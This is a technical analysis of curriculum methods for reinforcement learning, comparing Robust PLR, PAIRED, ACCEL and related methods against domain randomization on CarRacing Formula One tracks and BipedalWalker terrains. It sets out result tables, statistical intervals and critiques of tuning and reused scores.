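Jiang and colleagues trained 10 drivers with each of five methods: DR, PLR, Robust PLR, PAIRED and REPAIRED. Each driver trained for 5 million steps (40 million simulator steps), then drove all 20 CarRacing-F1 tracks without further training. On Tesla V100 graphics processors, a training run took about 18 hours for DR and for both versions of PLR, so storing and scoring tracks added no noticeable running time. PAIRED and REPAIRED, which train extra networks, took about 24 hours.

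### The size of the gain

| Method | Mean return on the 20 tracks | Difference from DR | Approximate 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR | 534 ± 7 | +193 | 140 to 245 |
| PLR | 408 ± 12 | +67 | 15 to 120 |
| DR | 341 ± 22 | | |
| REPAIRED | 293 ± 18 | −48 | −110 to 10 |
| PAIRED | 19 ± 15 | −322 | −380 to −265 |

The ± figures are standard errors, which indicate how far an average over 10 runs is likely to be from the average over a very large number of runs. For Robust PLR and DR, the standard error of the difference is √(22² + 7²), or about 23 points. With so few runs, a 95% interval extends roughly 2.2 standard errors either side of the measured gain, from about 140 to 245 points. Jiang and colleagues used Welch's t-test, which allows one group to vary more than the other, and found Robust PLR's lead over every other method statistically significant (p < 0.001).

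The gain is 57% of DR's score, but that percentage means little because the time penalty lowers every score and a bad driver can finish below zero. The gain in points is easier to interpret.

Robust PLR was also more consistent. DR's standard error of 22 over 10 runs implies that its runs typically differed from their average by about 70 points, compared with about 22 for Robust PLR. A DR run two standard deviations above average would score about 480, and a Robust PLR run two standard deviations below average would score about 490, so the two methods' scores probably overlap very little.

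Robust PLR beat DR on all 20 tracks, by 91 to 292 points. The next table lists the largest gains first. Its last column is for AttentionAgent, an earlier driving agent that Tang, Nguyen and Ha published in 2020.

| Track | DR | PLR | Robust PLR | Robust PLR minus DR | REPAIRED | PAIRED | AttentionAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | 298 | 411 | 590 | 292 | 295 | −35 | 372 |
| Russia | 382 | 479 | 649 | 267 | 419 | 51 | 732 |
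| Mexico | 458 | 561 | 712 | 254 | 415 | 67 | 580 |
| Hungary | 465 | 533 | 708 | 243 | 414 | 98 | 769 |
| Singapore | 336 | 386 | 566 | 230 | 274 | −35 | 276 |
| Germany | 274 | 388 | 499 | 225 | 272 | −33 | 214 |
| Monaco | 268 | 360 | 486 | 218 | 256 | −28 | 835 |
| Australia | 484 | 545 | 692 | 208 | 414 | 100 | 826 |
| Austria | 409 | 442 | 615 | 206 | 345 | 92 | 511 |
| France | 279 | 290 | 478 | 199 | 240 | −81 | 153 |
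| Spain | 433 | 482 | 622 | 189 | 358 | 134 | 759 |
| Italy | 461 | 588 | 625 | 164 | 371 | 132 | 798 |
| Malaysia | 236 | 283 | 400 | 164 | 200 | −26 | 300 |
| Portugal | 324 | 407 | 483 | 159 | 265 | −49 | 606 |
| Belgium | 328 | 327 | 474 | 146 | 293 | 72 | 668 |
| Brazil | 309 | 387 | 455 | 146 | 256 | 76 | 145 |
| UK | 393 | 456 | 538 | 145 | 380 | 138 | 729 |
| USA | 263 | 243 | 381 | 118 | 120 | −119 | −192 |
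| China | 115 | 84 | 228 | 113 | 7 | −101 | 344 |
| Netherlands | 328 | 418 | 419 | 91 | 307 | 70 | 131 |

Even the smallest gain, in the Netherlands, is about 2.5 times its standard error. The 20 tracks are not 20 independent confirmations, however, because the same 10 drivers from each method drove all of them. (The averages of these rows also differ slightly from the published means. They give Robust PLR 531 and DR 342, a gain of 189 instead of 193. Perhaps the two sets of figures come from separate rounds of testing.)

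Plain PLR gained much less than Robust PLR. It beat DR on 17 tracks, but its average lead was only 67 points, and the interval comes fairly close to zero. DR trains only on new random tracks, and PLR trains on them about half the time. Robust PLR makes a single change to PLR, never training on new random tracks, and this added the other 126 points of its lead. Scores rise as the share of training on new random tracks falls, from 341 for DR to 408 for PLR and 534 for Robust PLR, as one would expect if the selected tracks give better practice.

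Selection had a surprisingly large effect, given how mild it is under the car racing settings. A modest increase in the number of sharp bends may be enough to make a large difference.

Some of the gain may also come from replay itself. Giving each track a random score while leaving the rest of Robust PLR unchanged would test this, but Jiang and colleagues did not report such a control for car racing. Their result is therefore strong evidence that the whole procedure beats uniform sampling, but weaker evidence that the regret estimate is responsible.

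### What 534 points mean on the track

Rearranging the reward rule gives

share of track covered = (return + 0.1 × steps) / 1000

Repeating actions does not change this sum. Jiang and colleagues modelled their driver on *pytorch car caring*, a public program for the standard environment, and that program adds up the rewards from all the repeated steps, including time penalties.

Jiang and colleagues published returns but not the number of steps each attempt lasted. The time limits still put bounds on how much of the track the cars covered. They average 1,950 steps over the 20 tracks, so the time penalty averages at most 195 points. Robust PLR's drivers therefore covered between 53% and 73% of the track on average, and DR's between 34% and 54%. Attempts stop early when the car strays too far from the road, and if many did, the true figures are below the upper ends of these ranges.

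The gain of 193 points equals about a fifth of a lap if both kinds of driver lasted equally long. Robust PLR's drivers probably stayed on the road longer, in which case they gained more distance than that, because they lost 0.1 points for each extra step.

Robust PLR is still a long way from mastering the circuits. The Farama Foundation lists a reward threshold of 900 for the standard environment, which has shorter tracks. On the Formula One tracks, a car that completes a lap just as time runs out gets the lowest possible score for a full lap, which is 850, 800 or 750 depending on whether the limit is 1500, 2000 or 2500 steps. Robust PLR's best averages were 712 in Mexico and 708 in Hungary, both with a limit of 2000 steps. Its average was below the minimum for a complete lap on every circuit, so at least some attempts on each one must have failed to complete a lap.

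An average of 534 could come from drivers that usually get a bit past halfway, or from a mixture of complete laps and early crashes. The worst attempts help a little in telling these apart. Jiang and colleagues took each driver's lowest return in 10 attempts at a track, then averaged these over the 10 drivers from each method. Robust PLR had the highest average on many of the tracks, including Russia and the USA, which they describe as challenging. So its higher overall average on those tracks did not come from mixing very good attempts with very bad ones.

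They present this as further evidence for the benefits of minimax regret, but the minimum returns partly repeat the finding about the averages, since a method that raises all of its scores by 200 points also raises its lowest scores by 200. These figures also describe a driver's worst *attempt* at each track, whereas minimax regret concerns its worst *track*.

Judging by average returns, Robust PLR seems to have improved driving generally, though somewhat less on the hardest circuits. China was the lowest-scoring track for both DR and Robust PLR, and the gain there was only 113 points, the second smallest of the 20. DR's next weakest tracks were Malaysia and the USA, where Robust PLR's gains were also below average. A method that mainly repaired the worst failures should have shown its largest gains on these tracks. This comparison is rough, because the best possible return differs a little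 between tracks and the guarantee covers only the kinds of track that can appear in training.

### Why PAIRED and REPAIRED fell below DR

PAIRED also trains on high-regret tracks, but its agents averaged only 19 points overall, and their average was negative on nine of the tracks. On the USA track they scored −119, so they covered at most 8% of the circuit before time ran out.

Jiang and colleagues found that PAIRED's generator drifted toward simple tracks that suited the antagonist, and that this led the protagonist, the student evaluated at test time, to drive badly. By the end of training, the protagonist could no longer drive successfully even on the standard CarRacing tracks.

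The generator gets the most reward from easy tracks until the protagonist masters them. Here the protagonist never did, so it encountered fewer and fewer difficult bends, which left it little chance to recover.

The regret estimate may have been roughly right here. A driver that fails on a simple track has high regret on it, since a good driver would score around 900. The weak assumption was that training on high-regret tracks would make the student better at them.

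REPAIRED scored 293 points, much better than PAIRED, and its tracks were more complex. Jiang and colleagues found its lead over PAIRED statistically significant (p < 0.001). REPAIRED scored 48 points below DR, which they describe as underperforming, but the standard error of that difference is about 28, so the two methods could be equally good. REPAIRED beat DR on one track, Russia.

REPAIRED and Robust PLR both replay tracks with high estimated regret, but their scores differed by 241 points. They differ mainly in where new tracks come from, although REPAIRED also estimates regret with MaxMC rather than positive value loss. Jiang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may be a poor way to train PAIRED's generator. The four methods that use regret scored from 19 to 534, so whether a curriculum targets regret is, by itself, a poor predictor of how well it will work.

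However, trained generators can work in racing. *Environment as Policy* (Xing et al., 2025) uses a second reinforcement learning policy to design training tracks for drones, and this approach outperformed existing ways of shaping the environment. The drones flew unseen tracks in simulation and in the real world. The second policy adjusts the tracks to the racer's performance to keep them challenging but achievable, which may help it avoid PAIRED's failure.

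### The comparison with AttentionAgent

Jiang and colleagues also tested AttentionAgent, which they describe as the state of the art in CarRacing at the time. It uses self-attention to give some parts of the image more weight than others. AttentionAgent averaged 477 points, 57 fewer than Robust PLR.

Robust PLR needed far less training than AttentionAgent, which used 8.2 billion steps and a population of 256 agents. Jiang and colleagues put Robust PLR's training at less than 0.25% of those steps, which is correct for the roughly 20 million simulator steps its drivers learned from. Including the steps used only for scoring raises the figure to about 0.5%.

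The scores are much closer than the averages suggest. AttentionAgent has the higher median, 546 against 519, and did better on 10 of the 20 tracks, sometimes by a lot. In Monaco it scored 835, close to the 850 minimum for a complete lap, while Robust PLR scored 486. A few very low scores pull down AttentionAgent's average, above all −192 in the USA. Leaving out that track cuts Robust PLR's average lead roughly in half.

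AttentionAgent's results also come from a single trained agent. Training more would have taken a lot of compute, so Jiang and colleagues used its creators' published weights. They acknowledge that they therefore can't reliably calculate a standard error. An agent from another training run might do well on the American circuit, or fail at Monaco.

"Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design" says that Robust PLR's gains "come purely from the induced curriculum." That is fair for its lead over DR, since the two share a network, a learning algorithm and a track generator, but not for its lead over AttentionAgent, which has a different network and training method. The safest conclusion is that a fairly ordinary agent with a good curriculum can roughly match a specialised one with a small fraction of the training.

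### Could tuning explain the result?

The final score includes the three tracks used to choose the training settings (Italy, Singapore and Germany). This probably did not inflate the result much, since the average gain per track is 189 points on all 20 tracks and 186 on the other 17.

This check can't rule out a broader effect. Settings that suit Monza and the Nürburgring may suit long, twisting circuits in general, and so also help on the other 17 tracks. DR should share some of this benefit, because the search for PPO settings used students training under DR. But that search covered only the first 300 rounds of updates, about an eighth of a full DR run.

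A more serious concern is that PLR received tuning that DR did not. Jiang and colleagues searched over two replay rates, four buffer sizes, two kinds of priority, two staleness coefficients and three temperatures, which makes 96 combinations if they tried them all. At 18 to 24 hours each, the 50 final runs would account for only about 1,000 of the 9,600 processor hours that the car racing experiments used, and tuning presumably took up most of the rest.

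But the tuning was for plain PLR. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* confirms that Robust PLR used PLR's settings, except that the scoring function was searched separately, with positive value loss selected for both. Plain PLR therefore benefited at least as much from tuning, and it beat DR by only 67 points. Even if all 67 came from tuning, the further 126 points between Robust PLR and PLR would still need another explanation. The settings might happen to suit Robust PLR better than plain PLR, but there is no particular reason to expect that.

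Robust PLR outperformed domain randomization with about half as many updates. More updates usually help, so its lead would probably have been larger if both methods had received the same number.

Jiang and colleagues' paper is also inconsistent about how many times each driver attempted each track. The main table's caption gives 10 attempts, but the text gives 100. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* keeps only the figure of 10. Most likely, each of the 10 drivers made 10 attempts, for a total of 100 per method. The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion, because extra attempts by the same 10 drivers would not reduce the uncertainty from having only 10 training runs. The paper's text also calls the ± figures standard deviations, while the caption calls them standard errors. Reading them as standard errors is more cautious because it gives wider intervals.

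None of these problems comes close to explaining a gain of 193 points. It is much less clear how much the gain depends on this particular track generator. DR was already a respectable baseline here, which Jiang and colleagues attribute partly to the frequent rewards. A car earns points for every new tile, so it gets useful feedback long before it can finish a lap.

Jiang and colleagues used only one track generator, so they did not test how the results would change with, for example, more hairpins. Their maze experiments show how much the choice of generator can matter. When random mazes contained up to 25 wall blocks, DR's students solved about 40% of their attempts at the test mazes, and Robust PLR's solved about 60%. With up to 50 blocks and twice as much training, DR and all the replay methods solved most of the test mazes on nearly every attempt. The advantage of selection largely disappeared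 because the random mazes were now complex enough to teach DR's students what they needed. Jiang and colleagues considered the 50-block setting too easy to be informative and based their main comparison on 25 blocks.

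## Later car racing studies and the choice of track settings

Four later studies tested agents on the same 20 Formula One tracks, but only two trained new agents with both DR and Robust PLR. In one, Robust PLR led DR by 178 points, close to the 193-point lead in the 2021 experiment but much less certain. The other study added ice to the road and retuned the learning algorithm, and Robust PLR scored slightly below DR.

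Each study tested a new method. Azad, Gur and colleagues (*CLUTR*, 2022) and Mediratta and colleagues (*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*) tried to fix flaws in PAIRED. Teoh and colleagues added their novelty score to Robust PLR. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, 2022) studied ice that the driver cannot see.

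| Study | DR | Robust PLR | PAIRED | New method | Runs | Million steps | DR, Robust PLR and PAIRED scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 experiment | 341 | 534 | 19 | | 10 | 5 | original |
| Azad and colleagues | 342 | 531 | 26 | 468 | 10 | 5 (new method 2) | apparently reused |
| Jiang and colleagues (2022), icy roads | 581 | 543 | not tested | 616 | 10 | 5 | new runs |
| Mediratta and colleagues | chart only | 531 | 26 | 641 | 10 | 5 | apparently reused |
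| Teoh and colleagues | 214 | 392 | 105 | 553 | 5 | 5.5 | new runs |

It is fairly safe to infer that both papers reused scores from the 2021 paper. Their Robust PLR and PAIRED scores match the 2021 scores to the nearest point on every track, as do Azad and colleagues' DR and PLR scores. A new set of ten training runs would not produce the same scores on all 20 tracks. The averages differ slightly because the overall means in the 2021 paper don't quite match its per-track scores. So although these two papers seem to confirm the gap between DR and Robust PLR, they add no evidence about it.

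### The rerun on dry roads

Teoh and colleagues used the code released by the 2021 team. Robust PLR beat DR on 19 of the 20 tracks and lost on the USA track, 155 to 173. It beat DR by only 12 points on the China track. Both tracks were also among the three with the smallest gains in 2021, so the two studies have similar patterns across tracks as well as similar averages.

Robust PLR's lead over DR is highly uncertain, mainly because DR's scores varied so much between runs. DR averaged 214 ± 115, where the 115 appears to be a standard error. In that case, a 95% interval for the lead runs from about −140 to 490. (If it is a standard deviation, the interval is about 35 to 320.) A standard error of 115 over five runs means that the runs typically differed from their average by about 257 points, which is hard to get unless at least one driver scored near zero or below. Much of the average lead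 could therefore come from a few DR drivers that barely learned to drive.

Both methods also scored far lower than in 2021, DR by 127 points and Robust PLR by 142. Robust PLR's drop is about five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The listed PPO settings are the same as in 2021, and a mistake in the replay settings could not have lowered DR's score because DR has none. The cause seems more likely to be something that affects both methods, such as a software version or how the team ran the tests.

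The drop makes the case for the novelty score less clear. To apply the score to driving, Teoh and colleagues first use a neural network to reduce each camera image to a set of features. They then fit between 6 and 15 clusters to the features and actions from the 32 most recent levels. They weight novelty and regret equally when choosing which levels to replay.

This version averaged 553 points against 392 for Robust PLR, a gain of 161 points, or nearly four times its standard error. The largest gains came on the tracks where Robust PLR did worst: Monaco went from 139 to 641, China from −23 to 278, and the USA from 155 to 416. DIPLR, an earlier method that favours levels on which the student behaves differently than on the other stored levels, scored 499. Robust PLR's replayed tracks may have been too similar to one another.

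The new method's score of 553 is only 19 points above Robust PLR's 2021 score. The comparison within the study is fairer because every method faced the same conditions. But the two teams' Robust PLR scores differ by almost as much as the new method gained over Robust PLR in the study, so it's unclear whether adding novelty would improve a Robust PLR driver as good as the original ones. The new method's published replay formula also omits staleness, which had 70% of the weight in the 2021 car racing settings. If the code follows the formula, the new method removed staleness as well as adding novelty.

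Teoh and colleagues also tried novelty without regret, which scored 465. They conclude that novelty matters more than regret for choosing tracks. With five runs per method, the 73-point difference between novelty alone and regret alone has a standard error of about 50, so the data support only the weaker conclusion that novelty did at least roughly as well as regret.

### Repairing PAIRED

Mediratta and colleagues attribute PAIRED's poor driving to its generator settling too early on a narrow set of designs, and to its protagonist falling behind the antagonist and never catching up.

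To address the first problem, they gave the generator and both students an *entropy bonus*, a reward for keeping the probabilities of different actions spread out. To address the second, they used imitation, adding a penalty to PPO's training objective at regular intervals for acting differently from the other student. In the one-way version only the protagonist imitates, and in the two-way version both students do.

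| Version of PAIRED | Mean return on the 20 tracks |
|---|---|
| Original | 26 ± 15 |
| One-way imitation | 129 ± 12 |
| Two-way imitation | 220 ± 23 |
| Entropy bonuses | 498 ± 6 |
| Entropy bonuses and one-way imitation | 386 ± 12 |
| Entropy bonuses and two-way imitation | 641 ± 7 |

The entropy bonuses alone raised PAIRED's score from near zero to well above DR's 2021 score. Adding one-way imitation lowered the score, while adding two-way imitation instead produced the highest average in any of these studies. That version beat Robust PLR on every track except Mexico, by 110 points on average. Its lead was largest in the USA (287 points) and China (284), Robust PLR's two weakest tracks.

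Tuning probably contributed to the imitation versions' gain over Robust PLR. The search for their settings covered up to 200 combinations, about twice as many as the 2021 search for PLR. Both searches used the Italian, German and Singaporean tracks. However, the gain was 89 points on those three tracks and 114 on the other 17, so the settings don't seem to suit only the tracks used to choose them.

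It is unclear how much of the gain comes from better tracks. The tracks did improve, with sharper turns that began to resemble real circuits, but the students also changed. The 2021 drivers had no entropy bonus and no partner to imitate. The imitation term follows an earlier method, P2PDRL, which had improved robustness in students training on randomized environments, so two-way imitation might help a driver whatever tracks it practises on. Training pairs of DR drivers with the same bonus and imitation term would separate the effect of the tracks from that of the changes to the students.

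Azad and colleagues changed PAIRED's generator instead. That generator has to learn what makes a track and which tracks are useful at the same time, and it gets a reward only after placing all 12 points. Their method, CLUTR, separates these tasks. It first trains a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to encode examples as points in a space and to turn such points back into examples. This training uses a million random tracks and requires no driving. The generator then picks one point in the 64-dimensional space, and the network converts it into a track.

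With PAIRED's usual regret estimate, CLUTR scored 276 against PAIRED's 26. Azad and colleagues also tried a "flexible" estimate with no fixed protagonist, in which the better of the two students counts as the final driver. This raised PAIRED's score to 257 and CLUTR's to 468 after only 2 million steps. Some of PAIRED's gain may come from testing the better driver.

CLUTR's gains are unlikely to come from extra tuning, since the team reused the 2021 driving settings without searching for better ones. When they kept updating the track-generating network with the regret signal, the score fell by 29% with the usual regret estimate and 10% with the flexible one. This supports their view that learning both jobs at once was part of the problem.

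DR's lead over PAIRED in 2021 was therefore a lead over one way of training a generator. Three changes (entropy bonuses, a pretrained track space and a flexible choice of protagonist) each improved PAIRED by more than 200 points while regret remained its objective.

### Ice and a stronger baseline

Jiang and colleagues (2022) gave each road tile some chance of being icy. A car cannot accelerate or brake on an icy tile, and the ice does not show in the image. In training, the chance of ice varied from track to track and averaged about 6%.

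When the driver cannot see ice in advance, the right speed depends on how common ice is. Any curriculum that replays too many icy tracks therefore teaches the driver to go too slowly on dry roads, and replaying too few teaches it to drive too fast.

The team tested two corrections. *Naive grounding* lets Robust PLR choose the shape of the track but draws fresh ice at the natural rate each time. SAMPLR lets Robust PLR choose the ice too, but at every step a second simulator copies the car's exact situation and redraws the ice on all the tiles ahead, and the driver learns from what happens in that copy. The chance of ice in the redraw depends on the ice so far. If 3 of the first 30 tiles were icy, for example, each tile ahead has about a 9% chance of ice.

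| Ice on the test tracks | DR | Robust PLR | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 20% of tiles | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
| 40% | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 60% | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |
| 80% | −131 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 | −111 ± 7 |

Robust PLR had the lowest average in every row. Its drivers met less ice than DR's, even though icy tracks are difficult. Jiang and colleagues suggest that dry tracks allow higher returns and so leave more room for regret. SAMPLR's advantage appears mainly when ice is common, and is statistically significant from 40% upward.

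DR's 581 is the most surprising score in the table, because it is higher than even Robust PLR's 2021 score on dry roads. Ice should make the task harder, so the most likely explanation is that the team had retuned PPO. They cut the learning rate to a third, made 3 passes over each batch of experience instead of 8, and doubled the weight on learning the value function. They chose these settings by testing DR drivers. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* describes the test as five attempts at each of the usual three tuning tracks, with ice on 20% of the tiles.

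They also shrank Robust PLR's buffer from 8,000 tracks to 500, because this improved results on the validation tracks. By the same rough calculation as before, the smaller buffer has room for at most one new track in 40, instead of two in five. Robust PLR was therefore selecting tracks much more strictly than in 2021, but it still had no lead.

Naive grounding gives the best estimate here of the effect of choosing track shapes by regret, because it does not change the ice. It beat DR by 37 points, with a 95% interval from about −15 to 90. A small benefit is quite possible, but these results are not compatible with a gain of 193 points.

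This is the strongest reason to doubt that the 2021 margin is typical. The two large leads, in 2021 and in Teoh and colleagues' rerun, both came with the older PPO settings, which may have held back DR in particular. DR makes twice as many updates as Robust PLR in the same number of steps, so if each update was too aggressive, the extra ones might have hurt its performance. That is speculative, and ice remains a rival explanation, since training on slippery roads might teach careful driving that also helps on long circuits.

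Training 10 DR drivers and 10 Robust PLR drivers on dry roads with the newer PPO settings could distinguish between these explanations. This would take fairly little compute, about 360 hours at the 18 hours per run reported in 2021. If DR scored close to 600 and Robust PLR only slightly more, tuning would explain most of the original gain.

### Track settings that these studies left alone

Apart from ice, none of the five studies compared different versions of the track generator or the reward.

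| Setting | What the studies did |
|---|---|
| Ice | Tested rates up to 80%, but trained with one distribution |
| 12 control points | Kept throughout |
| Limits on how sharply the road bends | Kept throughout |
| 10 by 10 grid for generated points | Kept throughout |
| Training episodes of 1000 steps | Kept throughout |
| Test limits of 1500 to 2500 steps | Kept, except that Teoh and colleagues list 3000 for Mexico |
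| Reward for every new tile | Kept throughout |

CLUTR comes closest to varying the number of control points, because its million random tracks may use the same grid cell more than once. If the program picks cells uniformly, a track has 11.4 distinct points on average instead of 12, which is too small a change to be informative.

The number of control points and the bend limits matter most for the comparison with DR, because they determine how often a random track contains a hairpin. One could train DR and Robust PLR with 8, 12 and 20 points, and then again with looser bend limits. If DR does badly in the standard setting only because sharp bends are rare, Robust PLR's lead should shrink as they become common, much as it did in the 2021 mazes with more walls. If the lead stays the same, selection must help in some way besides supplying hairpins. With 10 drivers per method, testing the three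 numbers of points would take 60 runs and about 1,100 hours. However, very twisty tracks might be too hard for beginners, and DR could then fall further behind for that reason.

The grid cannot explain Robust PLR's lead over DR, because neither method uses it. The grid could affect DR's comparison with PAIRED and CLUTR, which do use it, because it keeps control points from falling very close together. Sampling DR's points from the same grid would remove this difference.

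Episode length could magnify a modest difference in skill. Suppose two drivers have a 90% and a 70% chance of staying on the road for 1000 steps. If the risk stays constant, their chances of lasting 2000 steps are 81% and 49%, so the gap grows from 20 percentage points to 32. Researchers could measure how much of the margin comes from episode length by starting the drivers at several places on each Formula One circuit and stopping them after 1000 steps. Longer training episodes would instead test whether practice on long laps helps DR catch up.

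The reward would also be easy to change. The simulator could award the points for new tiles only at each quarter of a lap. The 2021 team partly credited frequent rewards for DR's respectable driving, so if they are right, DR should do worse with delayed rewards. But the delay would also make the value function less accurate, and Robust PLR uses that function's errors to choose tracks, so it is hard to predict how the gap between the two methods would change.

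## The gain on BipedalWalker terrains

In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, walkers trained with DR averaged 61 points across six test terrains, where a full crossing earns a little over 300. Robust PLR's walkers averaged 103 and ACCEL's averaged 203. ACCEL also outperformed Robust PLR in later studies when ACCEL started on easy terrain, but one of those studies found no difference between Robust PLR and DR.

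Parker-Holder and colleagues trained 10 walkers with each method for 30,000 student updates, then gave every walker 100 attempts at each terrain. They ran two versions of ACCEL. The standard one starts on easy terrain, while the other draws its new terrains from the same full range as DR and Robust PLR. They also tested PAIRED and ALP-GMM, a method that favours parts of the parameter range where the student's returns are changing quickly.

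### Returns on the six terrains

| Terrain | DR | Robust PLR | ACCEL, full range | ACCEL, easy start | ALP-GMM | PAIRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal course | 261.9 ± 19.3 | 304.1 ± 1.8 | 316.9 ± 2.1 | 318.1 ± 1.0 | 301.5 ± 11.6 | 206.5 ± 30.3 |
| Hardcore | 23.8 ± 8.3 | 82.6 ± 8.5 | 163.3 ± 30.9 | 236.0 ± 8.9 | 29.7 ± 9.9 | −47.2 ± 10.6 |
| Stairs | 23.3 ± 4.4 | 48.0 ± 4.3 | 59.4 ± 10.5 | 91.7 ± 8.9 | 22.1 ± 6.3 | −27.4 ± 12.1 |
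| Pits | 11.0 ± 7.6 | 46.2 ± 11.3 | 49.6 ± 12.6 | 133.3 ± 39.1 | 98.8 ± 24.9 | −68.2 ± 9.7 |
| Stumps | −5.4 ± 5.5 | 7.5 ± 6.4 | 44.6 ± 49.8 | 188.8 ± 10.9 | −22.4 ± 17.2 | −76.0 ± 10.3 |
| Roughness | 52.3 ± 9.0 | 126.7 ± 7.3 | 211.7 ± 21.5 | 248.9 ± 12.3 | 44.7 ± 11.6 | −5.1 ± 25.9 |
| Mean | 61.1 | 102.5 | 140.9 | 202.8 | 79.1 | −2.9 |

The ± figures are standard errors over the 10 runs. The paper also gives standard errors for the means, such as 12.6 for DR, but these are too large to come from differences between runs alone. They match the result of treating all 60 combinations of run and terrain as separate measurements, so they mostly reflect how much easier flat ground is than stumps. Even if the same runs did badly on every terrain, the standard error of the mean would be at most 9.0 for DR and 6.6 for Robust PLR. With these upper limits, Robust PLR's average lead of 41 points over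 DR has a 95% interval of at most 18 to 65 points. ACCEL with an easy start leads DR by 142 points, with an interval of at most about 107 to 176.

Robust PLR gained most on rough ground (74 points) and Hardcore (59), and less on pits (35) and stairs (25). On stumps it gained only 13 points, about 1.5 times the standard error of the difference, so it may not have helped there. ACCEL with an easy start gained 194 points on stumps. It did worst on stairs, where it averaged 92, far below what a reliable crossing would score.

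Parker-Holder and colleagues say ACCEL performed almost three times as well as Robust PLR, the best of the other methods, based on the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores. On the plain averages above, ACCEL scored about twice as high. As in car racing, the lead in points (here 100) is easier to interpret than a ratio.

The methods that train a terrain generator did badly. PAIRED's walkers made good progress on the normal course but scored far below zero on pits and stumps, where they must often have fallen. Using a generator trained to minimize the student's return gave an average of −6. ALP-GMM, which does not use regret, scored between DR and Robust PLR overall but averaged higher than Robust PLR on pits.

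### Why standing still pays

Walkers trained with domain randomization (DR) averaged 262 points on the normal course, so most of them could walk. Their averages on the Hardcore, stairs, pits and stumps courses ranged from −5 to 24. This fits Parker-Holder and colleagues' suspicion that the walkers had learned to avoid falls instead of crossing obstacles.

Suppose a walker in front of a stump can earn 30 more points by crossing it and stopping before the next obstacle, but loses 100 if it falls. Trying raises its expected return only if it succeeds more than about 77% of the time (100/130). A beginner's success rate is far lower, so PPO makes attempts less likely, and the walker gets less practice at crossing stumps. Standing still is a *local optimum*, meaning that any small change to the policy lowers the return, although a very different policy would earn 300.

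A mixture of crossings and falls could also produce an average near zero, so the average does not prove that the walkers stood still. Returns during training give some further support to the idea that they did. In *Adversarial Environment Design via Regret-Guided Diffusion Models*, Chung, Lee and colleagues trained walkers for 2 billion steps on the same kind of terrain. With every method except the paper's own, the walkers consistently earned zero or less on their training terrains. Chung and colleagues conclude that random terrain is too hard for the walker to learn from.

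Attempting an obstacle is more worthwhile on easy terrain, because even a clumsy attempt at a low stump often succeeds. Regret scores are less helpful once the walker has learned to stop, because positive value loss is near zero wherever it reliably does so. This may be why Robust PLR did little better than DR on stumps.

### What 236 points on Hardcore mean

None of the agents met OpenAI Gym's standard for solving Hardcore, an average return of at least 300 over 100 attempts. To see whether the standard was achievable, Parker-Holder and colleagues trained an identical PPO agent on Hardcore alone for 1 billion steps. It scored 239, which they call indistinguishable from ACCEL's 236.

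ACCEL's walkers did about as well on Hardcore as a walker trained only on Hardcore, and they could also handle other terrain. The remaining shortfall may come more from the small network (two layers of 64 units), the PPO settings or the length of training than from the choice of terrain. The Hardcore-only walker's result also shows that PPO can learn Hardcore from scratch without a curriculum, so DR's score of 24 can't be due to Hardcore being too difficult for a beginner. A more likely cause is the much larger obstacles in DR's training range.

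Hardcore is a less independent test than the other terrains because the team tuned the PPO settings on it, comparing up to 16 combinations on walkers trained with DR. They then tried up to 12 combinations of buffer size, replay rate and staleness coefficient for Robust PLR, and four values for the number of edits in ACCEL. Robust PLR led DR by 59 points on Hardcore and by an average of 38 on the other five terrains. ACCEL led DR by 212 points on Hardcore and by an average of 128 on the others. Tuning may have widened the gaps on Hardcore, but the average gaps on the other terrains are also clear.

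The PPO search probably didn't favour DR as much as it seems to. If nearly all the walkers trained with DR stood still on Hardcore whatever the settings, their scores would have been little help in finding the best settings for learning to walk.

Simulation time is a bigger concern, because DR got only about half as many steps as Robust PLR and ACCEL. The extra steps nearly doubled training time in a later rerun for *TRACED*, where 20,000 updates took 37 hours with DR and about 70 with either replay method. DR probably would not have benefited much from more steps if its walkers had already settled on standing still, but the 2022 experiment did not test this.

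### POET and the five-parameter walker

Parker-Holder and colleagues also compared ACCEL with POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), which Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley introduced in 2019. POET is designed to produce many specialists instead of one general walker. Each run pairs a population of 20 walkers with terrains. POET randomly changes the terrains, filters them by return and gives a bonus to those whose parameters differ from those of earlier terrains. This bonus pushes the parameters toward high values.

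POET's creators grade terrain by three thresholds:

- The tallest permitted stump is at least 2.4.
- The widest permitted pit is at least 6.
- The roughness is at least 4.5.

A terrain that meets none of these thresholds is easy. Meeting one makes it challenging, two very challenging, and three extremely challenging. The stump and pit thresholds apply to the top of the range, so a terrain with stump heights from 0 to 2.4 meets the stump threshold even though most of its stumps are lower.

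For this comparison, Parker-Holder and colleagues used the five-parameter terrain from the POET experiments and trained for 50,000 updates instead of 30,000. The share of extremely challenging terrain in ACCEL's buffer grew, which they call a significant achievement because POET needs a complex stepping-stone procedure to reach that category.

Such terrain is not hard to generate. If the maxima are the same as in the larger version, uniform sampling meets all three thresholds about one time in nine (52% × 40% × 55%). Notably, ACCEL reached it through small edits to easy terrain, and the terrains still scored highly enough to stay in the buffer. A high positive value loss shows that the student sometimes did better than its value estimates, though it may still have fallen well short of crossing the terrain.

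Solved rates are a more direct measure. The next table gives the share of attempts in which the walkers solved each terrain, averaged over 10 runs.

| Terrain | Robust PLR | ALP-GMM | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcore | 0.21 ± 0.04 | 0.20 ± 0.04 | 0.65 ± 0.02 |
| Stumps | 0.04 ± 0.02 | 0.07 ± 0.02 | 0.44 ± 0.08 |
| Pits | 0.20 ± 0.09 | 0.58 ± 0.08 | 0.61 ± 0.08 |
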